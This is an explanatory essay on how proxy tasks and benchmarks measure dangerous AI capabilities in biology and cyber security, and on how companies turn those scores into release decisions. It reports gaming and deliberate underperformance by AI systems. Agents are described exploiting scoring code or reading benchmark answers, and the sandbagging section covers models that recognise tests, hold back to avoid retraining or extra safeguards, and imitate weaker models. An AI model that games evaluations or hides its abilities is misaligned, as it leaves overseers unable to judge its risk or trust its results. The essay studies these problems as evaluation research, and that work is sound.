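# Do Proxy Tasks for Dangerous AI Capabilities Track the Real Obstacles to Harm?

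## What a proxy task is and how its score is used

A proxy task is a safe, measurable task that researchers use in place of a harmful one they cannot test directly. Before releasing a model, AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it proxy tasks to judge whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio run similar tests. Companies use the scores to help decide how strictly to guard the model.

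Researchers cannot directly test whether a model helps a beginner start an epidemic, because that would require beginners to try to start one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that measuring the real task raises clear ethical and security concerns in cases such as biological weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. They recommend using proxy tasks that approximate the ability of interest, but acknowledge that performance on a proxy task does not always predict what happens in a real setting.

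### Threat models, bottlenecks and uplift

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. Without one, "dangerous capability" has no definite meaning, which is why *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, starts from a specific adversary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One concerns individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who try to obtain and use such a weapon. The other concerns state programmes with moderate resources. A language model could help a science graduate a good deal but add almost nothing to a state programme, so the same score can be alarming under one threat model but not the other.

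A bottleneck is a step in a harm pathway at which most attempts would fail. The pathways that worry Anthropic require both knowledge and skill, are easy to get wrong, and often contain at least one bottleneck. Suppose a project requires three independent steps, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02. An attempt would then succeed about 1.6% of the time. An AI model that makes both easy steps certain raises that to 2%, while a model that only doubles the chance of passing the hard step raises it to about 3.2%. A test made up of the easy steps would score the first model higher, even though the second increases the chance of success more.

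Uplift is how much better people perform with AI access than with the same resources but no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio, U = H<sub>AI</sub> / H, where H<sub>AI</sub> is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model added nothing. If people without the model score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable. The group without the model should keep search engines and other ordinary tools, because removing them would lower H and inflate the ratio.

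Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 conference articles, scientific claims can be poorly supported and policies can lack solid evidence when no one notices that a task is only weakly linked to the ability it is supposed to measure.

Testers also use results either to rule out a dangerous capability or to rule it in, which means showing that the model has it. Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 aimed to rule capabilities out. If a model missed the target, the company concluded that the model was below the threshold of concern, provided the testers had gotten it to perform as well as it could. Ruling a capability in requires meeting a higher standard and usually a trial with human participants, which makes it slower and harder. On a set of long virology tasks,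 Anthropic set the rule-out line at 50% and the rule-in line at 80%, and treated scores in between as a reason for more testing.

### Five kinds of proxy

Question tests give the model exam questions, often about troubleshooting laboratory work, and compare its answers with those of human specialists. In trials that score written plans, people with and without AI draft a complete plan, and experts grade it. In wet-lab trials, participants attempt harmless biological work in a physical laboratory, and researchers count the successes with and without AI. In simulated environments, the model itself carries out the task, for example in a cyber range, which is a practice computer network. One range in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a mock online shop from which the model has to extract data. Forecasts and expert judgement have no fixed task. Specialists estimate probabilities,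 or question the model at length and report how much danger they see.

Cost largely explains which of these gets used. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of running it on each new model at a fraction of that. A laboratory trial large enough to detect an effect costs millions. Safety researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, which is too slow to keep up with model releases. Labs therefore rely heavily on benchmarks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) finds that benchmarks make up around 40% of the biological risk evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

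### From a score to a risk

Reasoning from any proxy result to a claim about danger follows the same sequence, from the model's score to the ability behind it, then to the help a user gets from that ability, to success at the bottleneck, and finally to the change in real risk. Some proxies start further along this sequence. A trial with human participants, for instance, measures help directly and can skip the inference from the model's own score. But no proxy measures the change in real risk, and each step in the sequence needs its own assumption.

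Inferring a model's ability from its score assumes that the model used that ability to earn the score and that the testers brought out all of it. This is usually called internal validity. Either assumption can fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents whose scores overstate their capability because they accessed the benchmark's answers or exploited the scoring code, and OpenAI reports a similar problem with models that can look up solutions on the internet. Scores can also be too low when elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, is weak. A model may also recognise a test and hold back. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what its model can do.

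A capable model is of little use to someone who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Inferring from a model's ability that it would help the user in the threat model therefore assumes that the user can ask the right questions, spot errors and act on the remaining answers. In one Anthropic test, which used difficult questions about engineering harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker would not know which attempt was correct. To separate the model's contribution from the user's, Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to test people alone, the model alone, and the two together.

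Help with a test task leads to success at the bottleneck only if the task contains the obstacle at which real attempts fail. This condition is the most disputed. A person can write a sound plan and still lack the practical skill to carry it out. Researchers call such know-how, which is hard to put into words, tacit knowledge. The biosecurity specialists Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that it matters, though some thought people overstate it as a barrier. The seven outside experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI judged that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skill and critical judgement, and that the model's wrong details could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

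A model's success at a bottleneck changes the real risk only if some people want to cause the harm, would have failed without the model, and are not stopped by something else, such as a shortage of materials, the police or the model's own safeguards. No capability test measures all of this. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. SecureBio adds that the relation between scores and real-world uplift may not be smooth: coding benchmark scores rose fairly predictably, but use of coding agents jumped once they became good enough for everyday work, and nobody can say in advance where such a point lies in biology.

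### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to act on scores like these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties each dangerous-capability threshold to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. The relevant threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic announced its decision, it explained that the stronger protections apply if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not established that the model is sufficiently far below it.

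The most direct evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% (± 13) to the control group, 42% (± 11) to the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% (± 13) to the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, it had treated uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable risk and 5 times or more as significant additional risk.

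Opus 4's result was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic declined to rule out the danger because the result was too close to the limit. That seems right given the size of the groups. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have passed 2.8. The upper limit is harder to understand, because Ho and Berg point out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, so no result could have reached it if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale.

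The other results were mixed. Opus 4's best score in five attempts was 0.83 on one long virology task, above the rule-in threshold, and 0.72 on another, between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. It scored higher than the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic's threshold was 27. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the pathway, but also critical errors that would have made many real attempts fail. In the planning trial, every participant's plan contained critical failures, with or without AI.

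Anthropic called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real situation because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. It still kept a similar threshold, to be conservative. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a provisional precaution and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Under ASL-3, Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model and used classifiers to block a narrow range of weapons-related output. It said it might lift these protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

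The scores were only part of the reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had decided after its previous release to apply these protections to its next, most advanced model even if it had not established that they were needed, partly to gain practice with them. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what the tests revealed than it first appears. If an outside summary of a later system card, *Section 2*, is accurate, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

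Writing for the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg examined eight developers' published biological evaluations in light of the Opus 4 decision. They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in its precaution. These conclusions are compatible because, in their view, a poor benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. The models scored high, which left the danger plausible but unproven, and a policy that requires ruling out the danger calls for protection in that case.

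In July 2025 OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses and acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### Two readings of a proxy result

One can take such decisions as a sign that the tests are failing because they miss the real obstacles. If attackers fail because they cannot do the bench work or get a laboratory, then a model's ability to answer virology questions has little effect on whether they succeed, and a rising score mainly shows that models have become better at answering them. SecureBio reports this as a common objection, and those who raise it usually ask for trials in real laboratories instead.

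On the rival reading, it is an advantage that the proxy leaves obstacles out. A task without the hard physical parts is easier than the real thing, so a model that cannot help with the easy version will not help with the hard one, and a model that can help deserves caution until someone shows otherwise. Any error is then on the safe side. The case for tolerating such errors, which SecureBio and Vaccaro and colleagues both make, is that overlooking a dangerous model is far worse than guarding a harmless one. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, commends OpenAI's "High" rating as good practice because OpenAI did not wait for definitive evidence.

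The safe-side reading is the better guide to a release decision, but it depends on everything the test leaves out making real harm harder, which its defenders need to check in each case. Some omissions make harm easier. A determined attacker may have months where a trial participant has two days, and may draw more out of a model than the testers did. Ho and Berg note that even laboratory trials could overstate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to find, and understate it by ending too soon. A proxy score can thus underestimate the model's capability while overestimating the danger, and which error is larger depends on the test and the threat model.

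## Question-and-answer tests of hazardous knowledge

The source of a test's questions matters because a textbook question measures something different from a question about an experiment that went wrong. According to Ho and Berg, the tests that developers reported most often in 2025 were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), parts of the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). OpenAI and Meta have also built private question sets.

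### WMDP and textbook knowledge

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aimed to measure hazardous knowledge in models and help researchers remove it. Academics and technical consultants drew up threat models for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about what an attacker might need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The project cost more than $200,000. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology, but developers usually run a biology set of 1,273.

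The authors planned to publish the questions, so they could not include the most dangerous facts. Instead, they tested knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of those facts. Experts flagged sensitive questions for deletion, two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export rules. These precautions left gaps at some dangerous points. For example, the set covers the release of a pandemic pathogen only through questions about historical attacks. The authors also acknowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find most of their material on the building stage online.

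Much of the questions' textbook style comes from the plan to use them to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. Four-option questions give researchers a quick, automatic check of whether unlearning worked. Li and colleagues' own method cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The questions are less suited to testing whether a model could help someone in a laboratory, and Ho and Berg think many of them resemble a science quiz.

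Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP is a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which is decent evidence that removing the sensitive questions did not much change what the score measures. But this only compares one set of multiple-choice questions with another, so it cannot show that a model that knows the answers could help anyone use them. Li and colleagues also warn that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

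### ProtocolQA and the planted error

ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can correct errors in protocols, which are step-by-step written procedures for experiments. Jon Laurent and colleagues at the research group FutureHouse planted the errors in published protocols by changing or leaving out a step. The model reads the flawed protocol and a description of the result, then chooses the correction from several options. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 82 such questions. In OpenAI's version, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the model gets no options. It writes a short answer, which a second model grades.

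Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could get hold of the correct protocol. Suppose a tester changes a bread recipe so that the loaf bakes for ten minutes instead of forty, describes the raw loaf, and asks what went wrong. Someone who owns the cookbook can find the error by comparing the two pages, without understanding anything about baking. The same shortcut works for a published protocol. OpenAI's testers considered this cheating, so they stopped models with a web browser from visiting certain sites that host protocols. An attacker would obviously look there and wouldn't need AI to do it, so a model adds almost nothing on the exact task in the test.

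ProtocolQA could still be useful if the skill it tests carries over to other situations. Suppose the recipe is correct but the baker's oven runs cold. Checking the recipe against a cookbook won't explain why the loaf is raw. Someone has to reason back from the loaf to possible causes, which is roughly what a solver without the cookbook has to do with the altered recipe. On this defence, the score measures skill at diagnosis, and the planted error is only a convenient way to create a problem to diagnose.

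A planted error is written on the page, so a solver may find it by looking for a step that reads oddly, without thinking about the result. When a real experiment fails, the cause is often something the person did without noticing and so does not mention. Ho and Berg also think it is unclear how well artificial errors reflect real ones. I think the test still has some value, because spotting planted errors is not trivial.

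OpenAI had one model plant errors in protocols from the internet, then trained its downloadable model, gpt-oss, to find them. Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below the experts. But ProtocolQA's defenders would need to show that models good at finding planted errors are also good at diagnosing accidental ones.

One way around the problem is to base questions on changes that scientists made for their own reasons. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a test by the software company Benchling that draws its questions from real edits to published laboratory protocols. Such questions have no clean answer key, so graders have to score free-form answers against a weighted rubric.

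### Questions from the laboratory

SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety based VCT on problems that virologists had met in their own work. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the team recruited people by email and at a virology conference. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions. Review, editing and trials with non-experts reduced these to 322, of which 221 include an image. The team wanted questions whose answers nobody could find on the internet. A model can answer in its own words or pick from a list in which several options may be correct.

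OpenAI excluded online answers more strictly in TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues had biologists with doctorates write out protocols that they had personally used and that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, the biologist had to have changed several steps significantly. The biologists wrote three short-answer questions for each protocol, and each question described a step done wrong and the outcome. They concentrated on physical steps that are hard to learn from a text. After expert review, OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 protocols. Nobody can download the correct versions, which deals with Ho and Berg's main objection. The errors are still planted, but the people who planted them have done the procedure and have some idea of how it goes wrong.

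To build its BioKnowledge Proxy, Meta worked with Frontier Design Group and outside experts, who first identified laboratory work relevant to acquiring, producing and processing dangerous bacteria, viruses and toxins. They then matched this work to "proxy agents", which have similar properties but less potential for harm, and used the result to design questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting. Two hundred questions have one correct option and 100 have several. In its account of the design, Meta mentions no separate check of the finished questions, and its results list four models but no human score.

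This brings the questions closer to a threat model than VCT's, but it adds a second substitution. The test uses a written answer in place of laboratory work, and also a milder agent in place of a dangerous one. A model might do better on questions about the milder agent. OpenAI, for instance, filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss, and a filter like that could leave knowledge of the milder agent intact. A high score would then overstate the model's knowledge of the dangerous agent.

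### What an expert baseline means

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same test under stated conditions. Developers often describe a model as "expert-level" when it passes this score, but the baselines are not all the same kind of number. WMDP's baseline is the least documented of those here. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives it as 60% without describing the experts. The table also includes two private tests: a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge that OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test.

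| Test | Expert score | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 60% | Human experts, as given by AI Frontiers |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% | 80th percentile of experts, from Wallace and colleagues |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set | 80% | The experts' most common answer to each question, from Wallace and colleagues |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | Median of biologists answering in their own field, from Meta |
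| VCT | 22.1% | Average of virologists answering in their own sub-area, from Ho and Berg |

OpenAI's 80% baseline is the score of a group. Suppose ten experts answer a four-option question, four of them choose the right option, and the other six split evenly among the three wrong ones. The most common answer is right, although only 40% of the experts chose it. A model could therefore score below this baseline and still score higher than almost every expert who contributed to it.

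For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI compares models' scores with the 80th percentile of 12 biologists' scores, which is close to the third-best biologist's score. The comparison uses 52 questions, one per protocol. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a model that scores slightly above or below the 80th percentile has not clearly passed or failed.

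The experts' 22.1% average on VCT needs the most careful interpretation. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. Their low average is therefore good evidence that the questions are difficult and that a web search does not settle them. It does not mean that virologists fail to solve four out of five problems in their own laboratories, where they can repeat the experiment, inspect the materials and ask a colleague. On the test, they had to work out what had happened in someone else's experiment from a short description.

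The answer format lowers the score further. Suppose a question contains five statements and earns credit only if the respondent judges all five correctly. Someone with an independent 75% chance of judging each statement correctly would score 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%. Guessing would earn about 3%, compared with 25% on WMDP. We therefore can't conclude from experts' scores of 22.1% on VCT and 60% on WMDP that they know less about troubleshooting than about theory. Meta's results suggest how large the effect of format can be. The same four models scored 69.5% to 76.5% on BioKnowledge questions with one correct option, but 28.7% to 42.2% on those with several, though the questions may also have differed in difficulty.

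Scoring above the expert baseline is just as easy to misread. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the best model scored twice as high as expert virologists on VCT's text-only questions. The model is better than those experts at answering such questions, which doesn't make it a better virologist. Developers also apply the human baseline loosely. Meta compares scores on the 101 text-only questions with an expert score of 22%, which Wallace and colleagues give for the original set with images, and lists the expert score with a margin of error of zero. But people may find the text-only questions easier or harder than the rest, and a different sample of virologists would have had a different average.

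### The case for troubleshooting

VCT focuses on failed experiments because expertise is harder to get than written instructions. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of VCT, said in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that lack of access to the right expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. In an ordinary laboratory, a beginner whose experiment fails can show the result to an experienced colleague. Someone working in secret usually can't, and a model that gives the same advice would fill that gap.

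The best argument for testing troubleshooting in writing is that advice from a colleague already consists largely of words and pictures, so a written test can reproduce more of it than of the laboratory work itself. A user would describe what they did, attach a photograph and ask what went wrong, and many VCT questions have a similar form. No stage of a real project resembles a four-option question about theory. Ho and Berg accept most of this reasoning and consider VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

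Some evidence suggests that troubleshooting is a separate ability. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, to estimate what an attacker could get out of it. The model did well on long written answers about biological threats and on the tacit-knowledge set, but fell short of experts at debugging protocols. This gap would be surprising if all these tests measured one general knowledge of biology. The result comes from a single 2025 model, and differences between the baselines explain part of the gap, but it suggests that a high score on a knowledge test is a poor guide to troubleshooting ability.

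The test questions are an imperfect substitute for a beginner's questions, because an expert wrote each one and knew which details to include, while a beginner may leave out an important detail.

### Objections to the theory and the methods

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, doubt the theory behind these tests, which is that a model raises the risk of an attack by giving people easier access to information. They argue that getting information is usually an early step in a long chain, and that an attacker must still make a harmful agent and disperse it. They knew of no empirical study linking information from language models to success at the later steps. The paper recommends analysing the whole chain, including materials, specialised skills and laboratory access, instead of assessing only models' biological knowledge.

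Troubleshooting questions partly answer this objection, because they cover the later, physical stages, where experiments fail. But Peppin and colleagues ask for a measurement of whether the answers help people get through those stages, and a question-and-answer test cannot provide that, however good its questions are.

Their objections to method mainly concern studies in which people used a chatbot to plan an attack. One early study did not compare the chatbot with the internet. Published sample sizes ranged from about a dozen people to 100, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model without full statistical details. Gryphon Scientific was involved in most of the studies and also helped OpenAI write its tacit-knowledge set. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and later graded Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4. When several developers rely on the same specialists,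 a mistake in how those specialists think an attack would work can affect all the developers' tests.

A serious weakness of WMDP is that a model could score highly and still add little to a search engine, if low-skilled people can readily find much of the material online. VCT is less vulnerable to this problem, since even specialists with internet access averaged only 22.1%. The ideal comparison would be with beginners who have internet access, because they are the people in the threat model.

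Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Their conclusion applied to the models of 2024 and relied partly on studies that found no statistically significant uplift. Small studies can easily miss a moderate effect, so these results were weak evidence of safety even then. Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the methods is less dated, because it does not depend on how capable the models are.

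### Secret questions

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because developers keep many of the questions private. They have good reasons to, since an attacker could learn something from a question that comes close to real weapons work, and public questions end up in training data. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on material that included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which made those questions useless for testing the resulting model.

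But outsiders who can't see the questions can't tell whether an answer key contains mistakes, whether the wording gives answers away, or whether a "tacit knowledge" question requires any tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg write that they could do little more than trust developers' claims about such tests. They add that developers have an incentive to test too little or under-report what they find, since a dangerous result brings extra safeguards and delays. They don't think fear of helping attackers explains all of the secrecy, because developers also leave out details that seem harmless, such as how they elicited a model's abilities and who did the red-teaming (the deliberate search for dangerous behaviour).

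Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because private tests were holding back research on making models safer. They released the less sensitive questions and reported only overall results for the most sensitive ones. This let anyone examine the public questions, but it also shifted the test towards textbook knowledge, which is the weakest evidence of whether a model can give practical help.

A better compromise is for an independent organisation to keep the questions private and offer the same test to many developers. SecureBio already does some of this. OpenAI and Meta have both reported results on VCT and other SecureBio tests, which makes their models easier to compare than if each company had used its own test. Ho and Berg suggest that third-party evaluations may deserve more trust than developers' own. SecureBio's answer keys also need checking, but a panel of outside virologists could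 do that without making the questions public.

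## When failing a test shows that a model is safe

A low score can support a firmer conclusion than a high one, because failing a task that is easier than the real harm puts an upper bound on the danger. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the release of advanced AI, calls this an inability argument and compares it to trusting that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. The argument doesn't depend on a model's safeguards, just as trusting the infant doesn't depend on the locks.

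### Four conditions

Failing a test shows that a model is safe only if the tested skill is necessary for the harm, no other pathway avoids that skill, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and a person using the model does no better than the test assumes.

Suppose a model fails a test on why puff pastry rises, and someone concludes that it cannot help a beginner bake a pie. The conclusion is wrong if people can make puff pastry without knowing why it rises, or if the beginner can buy the pastry frozen. It is also wrong if the model would have answered well with a cookbook, or if it gave a half-right answer that a beginner with some kitchen experience could complete.

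*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about cyberattacks. It starts from the easiest harmful uses, because a model that cannot enable a simple attack is unlikely to enable a hard one. In its example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver looks for a hidden string of characters in a computer system. The model counts as safe on this pathway if it cannot raise the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled attacker.

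Someone therefore has to find out how non-experts and apprentices score without the model, ideally by experiment. Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. Skills that look harmless when tested separately may also be dangerous in combination.

### How much a failed test lowers the probability of danger

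None of the four conditions is ever certain to hold, so a failed test lowers the probability that a model is dangerous without reducing it to zero. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | H) × P(H)]

D means that the model is dangerous, H that it is harmless, and F that it fails the test. P(D) is the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous, and P(F | D) is the share of dangerous models that fail.

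In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 20%. The test is good, so only 5% of the dangerous models fail it, compared with 60% of the harmless ones. This means 10 dangerous models and 480 harmless ones fail, so a model that fails has a 10 in 490 chance of being dangerous, or about 2%.

If the testers elicit the models' abilities badly, so that 30% of the dangerous models fail, then 60 of the 540 models that fail are dangerous. The probability that a failing model is dangerous falls only to about 11%. A failing model's score looks the same in both cases. The strict upper-bound argument assumes that dangerous models never fail, which would bring the probability down to zero.

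A second test helps if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. In the first version of the example, failing another test of the same quality would lower the probability from 2% to about 0.2%. But if the 10 dangerous models failed because of poor prompting, they would probably fail a second test with the same prompting, so the second result would barely change the probability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this objection to a safety argument in which two claims rely on the same proxy method.

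### Poor prompting and missing tools

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, describes models that fail when testers ask a question without examples or tools but succeed in a better set-up. That set-up includes a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep track of its work and try again. *Frontier Lag* argues that if a paper reports a model's ability without these details of how the model was tested, its claim applies only to the configuration it used.

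*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy as treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because prompting methods and scaffolds keep improving. But failing a test shows that a model is safe only if the result is a ceiling on what the model can do. An easy task makes the test more cautious, while weak elicitation makes it less so, and a low score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

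How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker they have in mind. For an unsophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort. For a sophisticated one, they want testers to keep revising the prompts, scaffold and training on a separate set of practice tasks until the remaining failures seem to reflect the model's real limits and further work gains little. Even then, testers may not match a state that can train a model on its own secret database of software weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose a threshold low enough that a model below it could improve somewhat in an attacker's hands and still not be dangerous.

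### Models that hide their ability

A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this deliberately. By the end of 2025 that was harder to assume, because *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models recognised tests, behaved differently during them and imitated weaker models.

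Taylor and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game to test whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging, without knowing how any of them had been trained. It first examined the models' answers, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that weren't sandbagging. After a rule change let it train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

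The training worked much better than the detection. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less for an upper-bound argument, because the tester needs to know how well the model can perform, not why it performed badly before.

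The result may not carry over to more capable models. The first team had built the underperformance in directly, and Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance could be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms because of its own goals. The tests also had clear right answers, and training on other tasks did not restore the hidden performance. A tester who has no example of a dangerous task done correctly therefore can't count on this remedy.

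Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, needs no worked examples, but it has little to reward if the model avoids succeeding. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) says that failure even after such training makes a stronger case for safety, but warns that a model might recognise the process and hold back to avoid retraining or extra safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* rates models' recognition of tests as an open, high-severity problem for arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable. It says there is a strong case for dropping them from the safety argument it examines and relying on control, meaning restrictions and monitoring that should work even if the model is capable.

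### Changes after release

A test result describes a model at the time of the test. Users may later fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) or connect it to tools that did not exist then. *Safety Cases* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which substantially improved what language models could do by having them write out their reasoning step by step.

*Safety Cases* recommends leaving a margin of safety, which testers can measure by giving the model easier versions of the task. A model that fails even the simplest component of a cyberattack has a larger margin than one that almost completes the attack. The developer can also keep track of new techniques and repeat the tests, but this protects people only if the developer can still withdraw the model. It cannot do so once anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

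### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before letting people download gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a determined attacker could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, first to stop the model refusing requests and then to improve it in biology and cyber security. They trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data for biology, and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges for cyber security.

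An ordinary test can badly understate what a model can do. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused to answer. After the training, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%, so the original score was not proof that it couldn't answer the questions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model still scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, the test of planted errors in laboratory procedures, and below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. In cyber security, training improved its results on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and it completed none of the five cyber-range scenarios without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which more training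 on security puzzles did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker searching publicly available code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. Training the model on successful solutions, or having it pick the best of several possible next steps, raised its score by at most four percentage points.

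OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field. This conclusion is much more credible than one based on a test of the released model, because Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and gave it training that few attackers could match. Their results may still underestimate what attackers could achieve. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, that their scaffolds were simple, and that restoring the hazardous material filtered out of the original training data might have helped.

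The biological conclusion also depends heavily on the debugging tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for OpenAI. It noted that o3, an earlier OpenAI model rated below High, had passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests and missed only ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to exclude ProtocolQA from the decision because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

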